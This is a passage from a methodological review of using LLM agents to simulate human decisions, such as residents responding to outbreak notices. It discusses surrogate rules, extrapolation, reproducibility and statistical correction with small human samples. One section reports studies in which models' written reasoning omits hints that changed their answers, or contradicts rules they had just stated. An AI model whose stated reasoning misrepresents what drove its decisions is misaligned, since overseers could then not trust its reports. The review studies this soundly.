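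The epidemic in Dewberry Hollow can also be simulated without an LLM at every step. *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* fitted a curve to 462 LLM decisions and put it into a standard epidemic model. Compared with a model with no behavioural response, the peak was a seventh as high and the epidemic lasted roughly twice as long. There were one or several waves, depending on how infectious the virus was. Williams and colleagues had reported the same patterns. The personas and written reasons therefore aren't needed to produce these patterns, though the curve was still based on the LLM's decisions. A modeller with enough human decisions could fit the curve to those instead. Similarly, *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (2026) replaces live LLMs in the naming game with choice probabilities taken from them, and closely reproduces their behaviour.

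LLMs can also help write the rules. In *Beyond Black-Box Agents* (2026), Tang and Törnberg gave an LLM a description of Schelling's problem. It produced a rule much like Schelling's, with an extra term for empty squares nearby, and simulated residents following it formed segregated clusters. The LLM may have drawn on Schelling's model from its training data, as Tang and Törnberg acknowledge, but anyone can inspect and test the rule.

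*The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) simulates companies, regulators and funders whose decisions can come from either an LLM or a set of rules. It uses many rule-based runs, which take little compute, for statistics, and fewer LLM runs to examine the reasoning and check whether the results point in the same direction as the rule-based ones.

LLM agents have the best chance of beating simple rules when the input is language. A rule based only on the illness rate in the notice predicts the same response to "4% of residents fell ill yesterday" and "96% of residents stayed well yesterday". LLM agents may respond differently to the two wordings, as people may. The health office could test whether this improves the simulation by switching wordings halfway through an outbreak and comparing both models' predictions with the number of people who stay at home.

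## What cannot be checked when agents have no written decision rule

During an outbreak, a health office can compare two wordings of a notice by seeing how residents respond to each. It may also want to know what residents would do in an outbreak ten times worse than any the town has had. Nobody has human data on that, so the office has to decide how far to trust a simulation outside the conditions in which it was tested. A common objection to LLM agents is that they give less reason for such trust than a written rule does.

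### The argument about new conditions

The objection has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Researchers want simulations for conditions in which they have no human data.
2. If a written rule produces the decisions, researchers can examine it and estimate its parameters, which gives some grounds for extending it to new conditions.
3. An LLM agent has no such rule, so it offers only matches with people in the conditions tested.
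4. Its validity therefore does not automatically extend to new conditions.

LLM agents could still be accurate in new conditions, but matches in the old ones don't establish that they will be.

Much of the field simulates decisions for which there are no human data. *Recalibrating the Compass* (2025) distinguishes studies that replicate known experiments from those that simulate new phenomena, often with no human baseline. In *On the limits of agency in agent-based models* (2024), agents decide whether to isolate after reading the number of new cases, the change since last month and the size of a stimulus payment. The paper notes that no real data exist for future interventions. But a researcher who uses agents to find confusing questions before a survey will soon have human answers to compare with theirs. Some new conditions are also close to ones already tested. An agent that matches human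 decisions at 50 and 70 cases is fairly safe to use at 60.

To show what a rule offers, Zeng, Brown and Rounsevell, in *Too human to model* (2026), use the Bass model, a 1969 description of how new products spread. If F is the share of people who already have the product,

share who adopt this year = (p + q × F) × (1 − F)

where p is the influence of advertising and q is the influence of other adopters. With p = 0.01 and q = 0.15, 1% of people adopt in the first year, and 4.25% adopt in a year that starts with half of them owning the product. A company that plans more advertising knows which parameter to raise, though not by how much. Zeng and colleagues then think through an LLM version in which consumers discuss the product. According to their preprint, *Too Human to Model* (2025), such a version has no clear experimental levers, and modellers would have to adjust it by trial and error.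 This was a thought experiment, so it illustrates the problem but doesn't measure it.

Larooij and Törnberg point out that modellers often assumed decision rules that made sense to them, with no link to data or theory. Even a carefully estimated parameter can change when conditions do. The economist Robert Lucas criticised policy models on this ground in 1976, arguing that people adjust to a new policy, so relationships estimated under the old one may no longer hold.

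### From 100 cases to 1,000

Suppose the notice now gives the number of new cases, x, and the office has records of what people did on days with 10 to 100 cases. Two modellers each fit a rule to these records:

Rule A: P(stay at home) = 1 / (1 + e^−(−1.4 + 0.01x))

Rule B: P(stay at home) = 1 / (1 + e^−(−2.3 + 0.9 log₁₀ x))

A third modeller uses an LLM agent. The figures for people and for the LLM agent are made up:

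| New cases | People | Rule A | Rule B | LLM agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 21% | 21% | 20% | 22% |
| 50 | 30% | 29% | 32% | 31% |
| 100 | 39% | 40% | 38% | 40% |
| 1,000 | unknown | over 99% | 60% | 85% |

Up to 100 cases, all three models are within two percentage points of the people. At 1,000 cases, the two written rules are about 40 points apart, so at least one of them must be wrong by about 20 points or more. A written rule therefore doesn't guarantee a good prediction.

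Reading the rules shows why their results differ. In Rule A, each additional case multiplies the odds of staying at home by about 1.01, so 900 more cases multiply them by about 8,100. In Rule B, each tenfold increase in cases multiplies the odds by about 2.5. The office can check these assumptions against other evidence. Under Rule A, almost every nurse and shop worker stays at home, so the modeller could use employment records to cap the share at home. To test Rule B, the modeller could check whether a rise from 10 cases to 20 changes the odds as much as a rise from 50 to 100.

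The LLM agent's 85% is harder to assess. It may be the best prediction of the three, because the LLM's training text includes accounts of severe outbreaks and the rules were fitted only to mild days. But the modeller can't tell whether the figure reflects what people chose to do in those outbreaks, what lockdowns forced them to do, or what experts advised. A figure based on lockdowns would be too high for a town without a lockdown.

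### Asking the agent why

An LLM agent can explain its choices, and a true explanation would help predict whether residents will go out at 1,000 cases. If they go out at 100 cases because they can't afford to lose a day's pay, most will probably still go out at 1,000. If they go out because they think the risk is small, many will stay in when cases reach 1,000.

*What People Almost Did* (Kim and Boggust, 2026) gives the example of two pregnant women who miss an automated health call, one because she shares a phone and the other because she distrusts the caller. Efforts to build trust might help the second woman but not the first. Kim and Boggust want researchers to check whether agents' reasons match those of the people they represent. They separate this from faithfulness, which is whether the stated reasons reflect what produced the LLM's decision, and an explanation can pass either test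 and fail the other.

Researchers often test whether a model's written reasoning is faithful by adding a hint to a multiple-choice question, such as a remark that the user favours a certain answer. If the hint changes the model's answer, they check whether the reasoning mentions the hint. In 2025, Chen and colleagues found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, ran the test on 12 open-weight reasoning models and found rates from 39.7% to 89.9%. A keyword search found acknowledgements of the hint in about 87.5% of the models' reasoning texts but only 28.6% of their final answers, so a modeller who saves only the agents' replies may lose most of the acknowledgements. These rates are rough, since three ways of classifying the same cases gave overall results up to 12.9 percentage points apart. They also come from exam questions,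 which differ from decisions made in character.

Playing a character may make the problem worse. Formatting a persona as bullet points can greatly change how often agents cooperate, but an agent explaining its move in character has no reason to mention the formatting. Task difficulty may matter too. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites evidence that reasoning tends to be faithful when a model needs it to perform the task, and that models sometimes keep writing long after settling on an answer. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) also links task difficulty to how much written reasoning affects the answer. An LLM can answer a yes-or-no question about staying at home without working anything out, so its explanation may have little to do with its answer.

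*Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* (Wang, 2026) used poker to find where agents' actions depart from their reasoning. At each turn, agents wrote down their estimated chance of winning, the chance they needed to break even, a rule for choosing, and their decision. In a related test, Claude Haiku 4.5 carried out its stated decision more than 99% of the time. However, in 218 of 1,928 decisions, it broke the rule it had just written. In one case, it estimated a 42% chance of winning when it needed 16.7%, wrote a rule that told it to raise, and then only matched the bet. All but one of these errors were on the cautious side. Telling the agent to apply its rule mechanically roughly halved the error rate, and DeepSeek-Reasoner broke its own rules much less often. If residents of the town had Haiku's tendency, they might write that they stay in only above 100 cases and then stay in at 70.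 A modeller who relied on the written rule would expect a larger epidemic than the simulation produced.

A model's stated reason is more useful as a prediction to test. *It's Time to Optimize LLMs for Self-Consistency* (2026) describes a method that changes the factor the model called decisive and checks whether its behaviour changes accordingly. Carol, a simulated resident of Dewberry Hollow, said she went to work partly for the money, which suggests that residents with enough savings would go out less. When Williams and Hosseinichimeh gave them those savings, more of them went out. The savings may also have changed the residents' attitude to work, so this is only a rough test.

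Some evidence is more favourable to stated reasons. In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini on the choices of 100 invented characters. Macbeth, for example, chose between flats using random weights for five features, such as ceiling height. The models saw the choices but never the weights. When the researchers asked how much each feature mattered, the answers correlated at 0.54 and 0.50 with the weights estimated from the models' own choices. Extra training in giving such reports raised the correlations to about 0.75. The original models' answers barely correlated with these weights, so common sense doesn't explain the result. LLMs can report something true about how they decide, but a correlation of 0.54 leaves about 70% of the variance unexplained, and the researchers could check the reports only against the models' choices.

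Even if an LLM's stated reasons reflect how it made a decision, they may differ from people's reasons. In *Reason-Mediated Behavioral Models for Auditing LLM Social Simulators* (Pandey and Jajoo, 2026), 94 women in India rated three sunscreens and explained their ratings. The researchers coded the explanations for seven kinds of reason, such as price and trust in the product's claims. These codes substantially improved predictions of how likely the women were to buy each product. The LLM's reasons sounded plausible but often just repeated the product description. The study is small, both authors work for a startup, and the women may have been justifying ratings they had already given.

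### People are opaque too

Defenders of LLM agents can reply that nobody can read a person's decision rule either. Kim and Boggust acknowledge that people have only partial access to their own mental processes. Psychologists still predict behaviour by running experiments, and they could study LLM agents the same way. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks a model is useless without a readable rule.

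An experiment with people at 100 cases studies the same kind of decision-maker that will face 1,000. A modeller who uses an LLM agent also has to assume that two different kinds of decision-maker will keep agreeing. *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method* uses the term "alienness" for human-like results that come from non-human mechanisms. For example, small language models have learned to do a form of addition with trigonometry. In simulated personality tests, LLMs' traits correlate with one another much more strongly than people's do. Such agents could match people on every average tested and still diverge from them in a new situation.

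### What wider testing can support

Anthis and colleagues see several problems as tractable: alienness, poor generalisation, bias, lack of diversity and the tendency to please the user. They expect AI systems to become more human-like because both people and AI benefit from accurate models of the same world. They also suggest that as training data grow, they will cover more situations. These hopes are reasonable, but more capable models have not always been better simulators. In the Columbia study of digital twins, GPT-5 did no better than GPT-4.1.

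Their practical proposal is more persuasive. They want researchers to test agents on results that were unavailable during training, register the agents' predictions in advance alongside human experts' forecasts, and identify where agents succeed. They also suggest checking accuracy on results that people find hard to predict, because simulation could add the most there.

How much such tests prove depends on how researchers choose the conditions. If agents pass in all 59 scenarios drawn at random from a defined set, the researcher can be 95% confident that they would fail in less than 5% of the set, because 0.95⁵⁹ is just under 0.05. Manning and Horton's random sample of games supports this general kind of claim, and Centaur's tests on new tasks also go beyond simple repetition. But if every scenario tested has between 10 and 100 cases, even thousands of passes are little evidence that agents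 would pass with 1,000 cases.

To test extrapolation, the modeller could adjust the agents using only days with up to 50 cases, then predict behaviour on days with 50 to 100. Predicting behaviour in other towns that reached 1,000 cases would be a harder test. The modeller should test rules A and B in the same way. If the LLM agents repeatedly predict better than these rules outside the range used for adjustment, that would be a good reason to prefer the agents, even though nobody can read their rule.

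Li and Tao warn that agents trained on behavioural data may generalise poorly under the kind of change that policy simulations explore. In *The Epi-LLM Framework*, for example, agents reproduced the broad human tendency to quarantine when an illness seems severe, but changing only the location in the prompt did not produce cultural differences in behaviour. To produce those differences, the modeller also had to specify attitudes and norms.

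Safety training could cause a failure that appears only in extreme conditions. Taillandier and colleagues argue that models trained to be harmless may avoid aggressive or antisocial behaviour, so a simulation could miss plausible disasters. This might not matter in an outbreak of 50 cases, but at 1,000 cases, real residents might hoard medicine, threaten health workers or hide symptoms. Agents that don't do these things would make the outbreak look more manageable than it is.

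Anthis and colleagues consider LLM agents ready for pilot studies and for exploring ideas, where false positives do less harm. Larooij and Törnberg also think simulations with these agents could be useful for generating ideas, but they are more critical of using them to produce research findings. In their view, the simulations lack both the simplicity that lets Schelling's model clarify a mechanism and the empirical support of a data-driven model. The two groups disagree more about policies that nobody can try on people. Anthis and colleagues suggest testing individual components of such simulations with human participants as partial validation. In the town, that could mean separate experiments on notices and sick pay, although agents that pass both could still interact unrealistically.

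### Recovering a rule from the agent

Interpretability research, which studies the computations inside a model, may eventually let researchers inspect an LLM's decision process directly. If it showed that an agent's choice depends on perceived risk and lost pay, researchers could alter each factor inside the model and see how the choice changes. They could then check whether the same factors still drive the choice at 1,000 cases. Anthis and colleagues consider this approach promising but note that current methods have had limited success in realistic settings. The findings would describe only the LLM, so researchers would still have to compare them with how people decide.

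Researchers can already fit a simple rule to an agent's choices, as they did for Dewberry Hollow. *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* calls this rule a surrogate and gives it two to 12 parameters. For a simulated economy, it fits one six-parameter logistic curve to agents' decisions to work and another to how much they spend. Each curve includes a parameter for the interest rate. The surrogate then replaces the LLM in the same environment.

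Surrogates make a thorough search affordable because they can run it on a laptop. Larooij and Törnberg calculate that a simulation with 100 agents, ten interactions per step and 100 steps needs 100,000 LLM calls. At June 2025 prices, one run cost about $5 with a very cheap model and $100 with GPT-4.1. Trying every combination of ten values for each of two parameters, with ten runs per combination, would have cost $5,000 with the cheap model or $100,000 with GPT-4.1.

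A surrogate also shows how the agent behaves beyond the range of the human data. The modeller can query the LLM at 1,000 cases as often as necessary, so a curve fitted to the agent's responses doesn't have to extrapolate as Rules A and B do. If the curve levels off at 500 cases, the office could look for evidence that people's responses do too. But the surrogate covers only the factors the modeller varied. If the agent also reacts to the word "outbreak" and every prompt contained it, the fitted rule won't show that reaction.

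### Letting the LLM read and a rule decide

Modellers can avoid part of the problem by using the LLM only to interpret language. In *Towards Agentic Agent-based Models* (2026), one resident of Schelling's checkerboard uses an LLM to read descriptions of its neighbours and count how many are similar or different. Schelling's original rule then determines whether the resident is satisfied. An error in the count is easy to find, and the rule's threshold is still a number that anyone can change.

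In the town, an LLM could read the notice and rate how dangerous the outbreak sounds to a given resident, from 0 to 10. A written rule would turn that rating, the resident's symptoms and the pay at stake into a probability of staying at home. The modeller could compare the ratings with those of real readers and estimate the rule from real decisions. At 1,000 cases, the modeller could see whether the prediction depended on a higher danger rating or on the rule's response to it.

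Tang and Törnberg go further and use the LLM only to help build the model. In the version of Schelling's rule that their system wrote, a resident stays put if

α × (share of similar neighbours) + (1 − α) × (share of empty squares nearby)

is at least as high as the resident's preference threshold. A reader can see that this rule treats empty squares as attractive, object to that assumption, and remove it by setting α to 1. No similar edit is possible when an LLM makes the decision itself.

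Other combinations of rules and LLMs leave some decisions to the LLM. *SocioVerse2* (2026) includes a Twitter-like simulation in which LLMs play the core users and ordinary users follow rules. It also runs classic models twice, once with a rule making the decisions and once with an LLM given the same information, to compare both the outcomes and the paths to them.

Zeng and colleagues doubt that modellers can easily justify which parts of a simulation should be rules and which should be text. If agents decide by counting how many friends own a product, their conversations serve no purpose. This objection is strong when researchers want to learn how decisions emerge from conversation. It matters less to a health office comparing notices, which needs an LLM only to read them. But the office's simulation will leave out behaviour that the rule has no term for, such as going out to look after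 a sick parent.

### Models that nobody can run again

Anyone with a board and some counters can still repeat Schelling's 1971 simulation. Williams and colleagues ran Dewberry Hollow on a 2023 release of GPT-3.5 that OpenAI has since withdrawn. Other researchers can reanalyse its decisions, but they can't test that model with a worse outbreak or a different notice. They also can't rerun it to find out how much of the difference between its decisions and DeepSeek's in *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* comes from the change of LLM.

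Even while a closed model is available, researchers can use it only through the developer's service, which may change without notice, and they can't examine the model's internal computations. Few developers release the base model, the version before training turns it into an assistant. Anthis and colleagues think base models might produce more varied and less biased answers, but comparisons so far have had mixed results.

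Researchers can keep a copy of an open-weight model and run it years later. They can also retrain it on human data or study its internal workings. The developer of the OLMo models in Young's test publishes the training data and code as well, so researchers can check directly for data leakage.

Open weights still don't give researchers a decision rule they can read. A modeller who needs a closed model's accuracy can repeat the main runs on a saved open model and publish every prompt, setting and reply from both. *ODD+LLM* (2026) and *EASE Configuration Facilitates A Reproducible Science of LLM Social Simulations* (2026) propose ways to specify simulations so that others can reproduce them. If the town ever has 1,000 cases, researchers could rerun the saved agents and compare their predictions with what residents do.

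## Correcting simulated results with a small human sample

A health office can use simulated residents without first deciding whether they are valid. It can ask some real residents the same question, measure how far their agents' answers are from their own, and correct the simulated result by that amount. Hullman and colleagues call this statistical calibration. It adjusts the final estimate rather than the agents, unlike calibration in the usual sense.

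### The basic correction

Suppose the office wants to know what share of adults would stay at home if the notice reported that 4% of the town fell ill yesterday. It builds agents for 10,000 randomly chosen adults, and 62% of these agents say they would stay at home. The office then phones another 100 randomly chosen adults and builds agents for them in the same way. Of the 100 people, 48 say they would stay at home, compared with 60 of their agents. The agents overestimate the share in this sample by 12 percentage points, so the office lowers the simulated figure from 62% to 50%.

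Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, developed this idea into a general method for combining a few trusted measurements with many predictions. For an average, it is close to a technique that survey statisticians already used. With hᵢ for the answer of person i, sᵢ for the answer of that person's agent, and tⱼ for the answers of the N other agents,

corrected estimate = Σtⱼ / N + Σ(hᵢ − sᵢ) / n

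The estimate is unbiased, meaning it would be right on average if the office repeated the whole procedure many times. Let H be the true average for people and S the average for agents. The first term averages S and the second averages H − S, so S cancels out however far it is from H. If every agent said yes, the estimate would be 100% + (48% − 100%) = 48%, which is the result of the phone calls alone.

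The errors cancel only if both groups are random samples of the same population. Suppose half the town never answers the phone, and agents overstate staying at home by 12 points for those who answer but by 20 points for those who don't. The average error across the town is 16 points, but the office subtracts only 12. If the office knows how likely each kind of resident was to be sampled, it can weight the answers to compensate.

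The agents must also be independent of the human answers used for the correction. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) stresses this condition. If an office rewrites its prompt until the agents match the 100 people, it will underestimate the agents' error and need new people for the correction.

### How much the agents add

An unbiased estimate can still be imprecise. The 95% margin of error is

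1.96 × √(Var(h − s) / n + Var(t) / N)

If people's and agents' answers correlate at 0.2, the corrected estimate in the example has a margin of about 12 points. The 100 phone calls alone give a margin of 10 points, so adding the agents makes the estimate less precise. When people's and agents' answers vary equally, the basic correction improves precision only if the correlation is above 0.5.

Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, solved this problem by giving the agents a weight, λ:

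weighted estimate = h̄ + λ × (t̄ − s̄)

A weight of 0 ignores the agents, and a weight of 1 gives the basic correction. The difference t̄ − s̄ averages zero, so any fixed weight leaves the estimate unbiased. With very many agents, t̄ hardly varies, and the variance of the estimate is

(Var(h) − 2λ × r × SD(h) × SD(s) + λ² × Var(s)) / n

where r is the correlation between people's answers and those of their agents. This is lowest when λ = r × SD(h) / SD(s), which gives

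Var(h) × (1 − r²) / n

The best weight therefore reduces the variance by the squared correlation. One can express the gain as an effective sample size, the number of people who would give the same precision without agents. It equals n / (1 − r²):

| Correlation between people and agents | Reduction in variance | 100 people do the work of |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 4% | 104 |
| 0.35 | 12% | 114 |
| 0.5 | 25% | 133 |
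| 0.7 | 49% | 196 |
| 0.9 | 81% | 526 |

The first row roughly matches the digital twins in the Columbia mega-study. In the town example, a correlation of 0.2 gives a weight of about 0.2 and an estimate of 48% + 0.2 × (62% − 60%) = 48.4%, so adding the agents barely changes the 48% found by the phone calls.

Adding more agents soon adds little precision. With n people and N agents, variance falls by a fraction r² / (1 + n/N), where r is the correlation between simulated and human responses. At a correlation of 0.7, 1,000 agents give a sample of 100 people the precision of 180 people, and no number of agents can raise that above 196.

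The formula ranks agents differently than most validation tests do. If every agent's answer is 12 points too high, the agents are no less useful, because the correction removes a constant error. But agents with exactly the right average add nothing to the estimate if their answers are unrelated to those of the particular people they represent. The relevant correlation is across people on a single question, not across questions for each person.

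### Experiments that mix people and agents

The same correction works for treatment effects. The office gives the notice to a random half of its human sample, corrects the average for each half, and subtracts one corrected average from the other. Broska, Howes and van Loon (2025), in *The Mixed Subjects Design*, propose experiments of this kind that treat human subjects as the gold standard and LLM predictions as "potentially informative observations". Researchers can use the design to calculate which mix of people and predictions gives the most precision for a fixed budget.

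Broska's team gained little from the method in their own application. According to Hullman and colleagues, the team combined 10,000 human decisions in moral dilemmas with 100,000 predicted ones, which raised the effective sample size to at most 11,275. About 78 predictions were therefore needed to replace one human decision, which corresponds to a correlation of roughly 0.35 by the formula above.

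van Loon and Kanopka (2026), in *Introduction to Mixed-Subjects Designs with the mixedsubjects Package*, describe software with several estimators for such experiments. One type has the LLM predict each person's answer both with and without the treatment, which removes some of the chance variation between the two conditions. Others allow a different weight in each condition, in case the LLM predicts one better than the other.

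Their worked example has a budget of $5,000, where each person costs $5 and each prediction costs one cent. The software recommends 970 people and 7,500 simulated cases with two predictions each. Under this plan, 97% of the money goes to people, even though the invented predictions correlate with the outcomes at 0.6 to 0.8.

The example also contains a mismatch that could easily occur in a real study. The true effect in the invented data is 0.3, but the recommended estimator gives 0.18, only partly because of chance. For half of the extra cases, the code derives the predicted answer with the treatment from an outcome without it, so these predictions are too low compared with those for the treated people. The unweighted version of the estimator would average about 0.14 on such data, and more simulated cases would only narrow the interval around the wrong figure. The office would make a similar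 mistake if it used long questionnaires to build agents for the people it phones but census records to build all the others.

### Fine-tuning or correction

Human answers can also improve the agents themselves through fine-tuning, which could raise the correlation. But an answer used for training can't also serve for the correction. Krsteski, Russo and colleagues (2025), in *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data*, tested how to divide human answers between the two. They used one question about what people had eaten in the past day, from which they calculated energy intake, and two opinion questions from Pew's panel. Four fairly small LLMs produced the simulated answers, and 100 people supplied the correction:

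| Method | Average error, uncorrected | Average error, corrected with the best weight | Average gain in effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic personas | 56% | 4.3% | 4.0% |
| Personas based on past answers | 51% | 5.4% | 6.9% |
| Fine-tuning on the same survey's earlier answers | 35% | 2.8% | 1.7% |
| Fine-tuning on other survey questions | 86% | 3.5% | 1.3% |

The fall in error overstates what the agents contributed, because 100 randomly chosen people would have given an unbiased estimate without any LLM. The last column shows the agents' contribution. The largest gain for any single question was 14%, for energy intake with personas based on past answers. Using the full weight of 1 instead made the estimates about as imprecise as discarding a third or more of the human answers would have.

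Krsteski and colleagues then divided 1,000 human answers about food between fine-tuning and correction. The error was lowest when 20% went to fine-tuning. Larger shares gave more precision but also more error, and the results became less certain. They recommend keeping 60% to 80% for correction. This range comes from a single question, so another survey might need a different split.

Researchers can partly avoid choosing between using their human data for training and using it for correction. Zrnic and Candès (2023), in *Cross-Prediction-Powered Inference*, divide the data into parts, train a model on all but one, use the remaining part for the correction, and repeat until every part has served both purposes. They found this consistently more powerful than setting aside a fixed share for training, though it requires training several models. Researchers can also fine-tune on data from other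 people's studies and keep their own sample for the correction. *Beyond the Mean* (2026) cites models trained on 2.9 million responses from earlier experiments. These models' prediction error on new experiments was 26% to 30% lower than GPT-4o's. The paper treats fine-tuning and correction as complementary.

### How many people a model is worth

Sometimes the office has human answers to many earlier questions but none to the new one. *How Many Human Survey Respondents is a Large Language Model Worth?* (Huang, Wu and Wang, 2025) presents a method for this case. It calculates how wide the simulated average's margin of error should be but doesn't correct the average itself.

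The usual margin of error shrinks as the number of simulated answers grows, so if the simulated average is off, the interval around it eventually excludes the true value. In the paper's illustration, 40% of people but 60% of agents would say yes, and the interval misses 40% from about 18 agents on. Huang and colleagues therefore try different numbers of simulated answers on the earlier questions and choose the largest number at which the intervals, widened by a fixed factor, still contain the human average for nearly all of those questions. Dividing this number by the square of the widening factor estimates how many people's answers would be as informative as the model's.

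On 385 opinion questions, GPT-4o's simulated answers were about as informative as answers from 58 people, the highest figure among the eight LLMs tested. For predicting how many pupils would answer a school mathematics question correctly, no model's answers were much more informative than those of 20 people. A survey of 58 people has a margin of error of about 13 percentage points on an evenly split yes-or-no question, and even a million simulated answers from GPT-4o would not justify a smaller margin. All eight models are now old, but the method works with any LLM.

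This number is not comparable with the gain from a mixed sample. A model can be worth 58 people by itself and still add the equivalent of only four people to a sample of 100, because its worth alone depends on how close its averages are to those of real people, while its worth in a mixed sample depends on how well it tells individuals apart. The figure of 58 also rests on a stronger assumption, that the new question comes from the same pool as the earlier ones. Even if that holds, the method guarantees correct intervals only for most questions, and the office can't tell whether its own question is an exception.

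### Relying on past validation instead

Most researchers who use LLM agents don't correct the simulated results. They show that agents match people in some studies, then use the agents without human participants in related ones. Hullman and colleagues call this approach "validate-then-simulate" and regard it as heuristic because it gives no statistical guarantee for the new study.

Even highly accurate predictions can produce misleading estimates. Hullman and colleagues cite a test in which predicted labels were 90% accurate, but a regression that treated them as real data was off by roughly 30%, and its 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only about 40% of the time. This can happen when the errors are related to what the researcher is studying, for example when agents overstate how much parents stay at home and understate it for other adults.

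A researcher who wants to use agents alone would therefore have to show that the agents' errors don't distort the quantity of interest. That requires human data on the same quantity, which would make the simulation unnecessary. Spotify's *When Can LLMs Replace Humans in A/B Tests?* makes the same point about testing product changes. The conditions needed to replace people with LLMs become less plausible the more a new change differs from past experiments, so the case for doing so is "least justified precisely when it offers the most benefit".

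Hullman and colleagues allow the use of uncorrected agents for exploration. A researcher can simulate many designs and run only the most promising ones with people, although agents that exaggerate effects will produce many false leads. If laboratories published how they used agents to screen designs alongside the human results, others could learn how far to trust such screening.

Correction isn't always worth the effort. Hullman and colleagues ask whether a researcher who has collected enough human answers to measure the agents' error would be just as satisfied with those answers alone. At a correlation of 0.2, using the agents saves the office four of every 104 phone calls. The agents are more useful when each human answer is expensive and a small gain in precision matters, as in some health studies.

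### What the correction cannot reach

The correction applies only to a quantity that the researcher has also measured in people. The 100 phone calls were about a notice of 4%, so the office cannot use them to estimate the agents' error at 40%. It could ask people about a hypothetical 40%, but it would then be correcting towards what they say they would do, and the margin of error would not reflect how far that differs from what they actually do.

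Correcting an overall average does not correct every group within it. When Krsteski and colleagues applied one correction for the whole population to a fine-tuned model, the error fell for six of the seven groups they list but rose from 4.6% to 7.3% for women. A claim about women needs a correction based on a sample of women, and the precision of the corrected estimate depends on the size of that sample.

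The correction also leaves the individual simulated answers unchanged, which matters most when agents interact. An error in the first day's decisions carries over into the second day's notice, and lowering the first day's percentage afterwards does not change how many simulated residents were infected. The office can't correct the second day in the same way, because no real residents lived through the simulated first day.

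The modeller could instead change the agents' probability of staying at home until it matches people's. This is ordinary calibration and may improve the simulation. But the guarantee for the average does not apply to the height or timing of the epidemic. To correct the peak, the modeller would need a random sample of real towns with outbreaks and a matching simulation of each. The sample size would then be the number of towns, however many residents each had.

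### A procedure and what to report

For an average or a treatment effect, the work could go as follows:

1. Define the quantity, the population and the precision needed for the decision.
2. Choose the LLM, the prompt and the personas using other data, then fix them.
3. Run a pilot with people and their agents to estimate the correlation. Use it to decide how many people to recruit and whether agents are worth including at all.
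4. Draw a random sample of people for the main study. Build their agents and the larger set of agents from the same kinds of data, with the same prompt.
5. Collect the human answers, and calculate the estimate with and without the agents. Choose the weight on one part of the human data and apply it to another, then swap the parts, so that the choice doesn't bias the result.
6. Repeat the correction separately for each subgroup that the conclusions mention.

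The report should include:

- the quantity, the population, how the researchers recruited people and how many declined
- the number of people and of simulated answers
- the exact model version, the prompts and the data behind the personas
- any human answers used for training or for choosing prompts, and confirmation that the correction used different ones
- the estimates from people alone, from agents alone and from the correction, each with its margin of error
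- the correlation between people and their agents, the weight and the effective sample size
- the agents' error in each important subgroup
- the cost of a human answer and of a simulated one, including the cost of collecting data for the personas
- every simulated result that has no human measurement behind it, labelled as uncorrected
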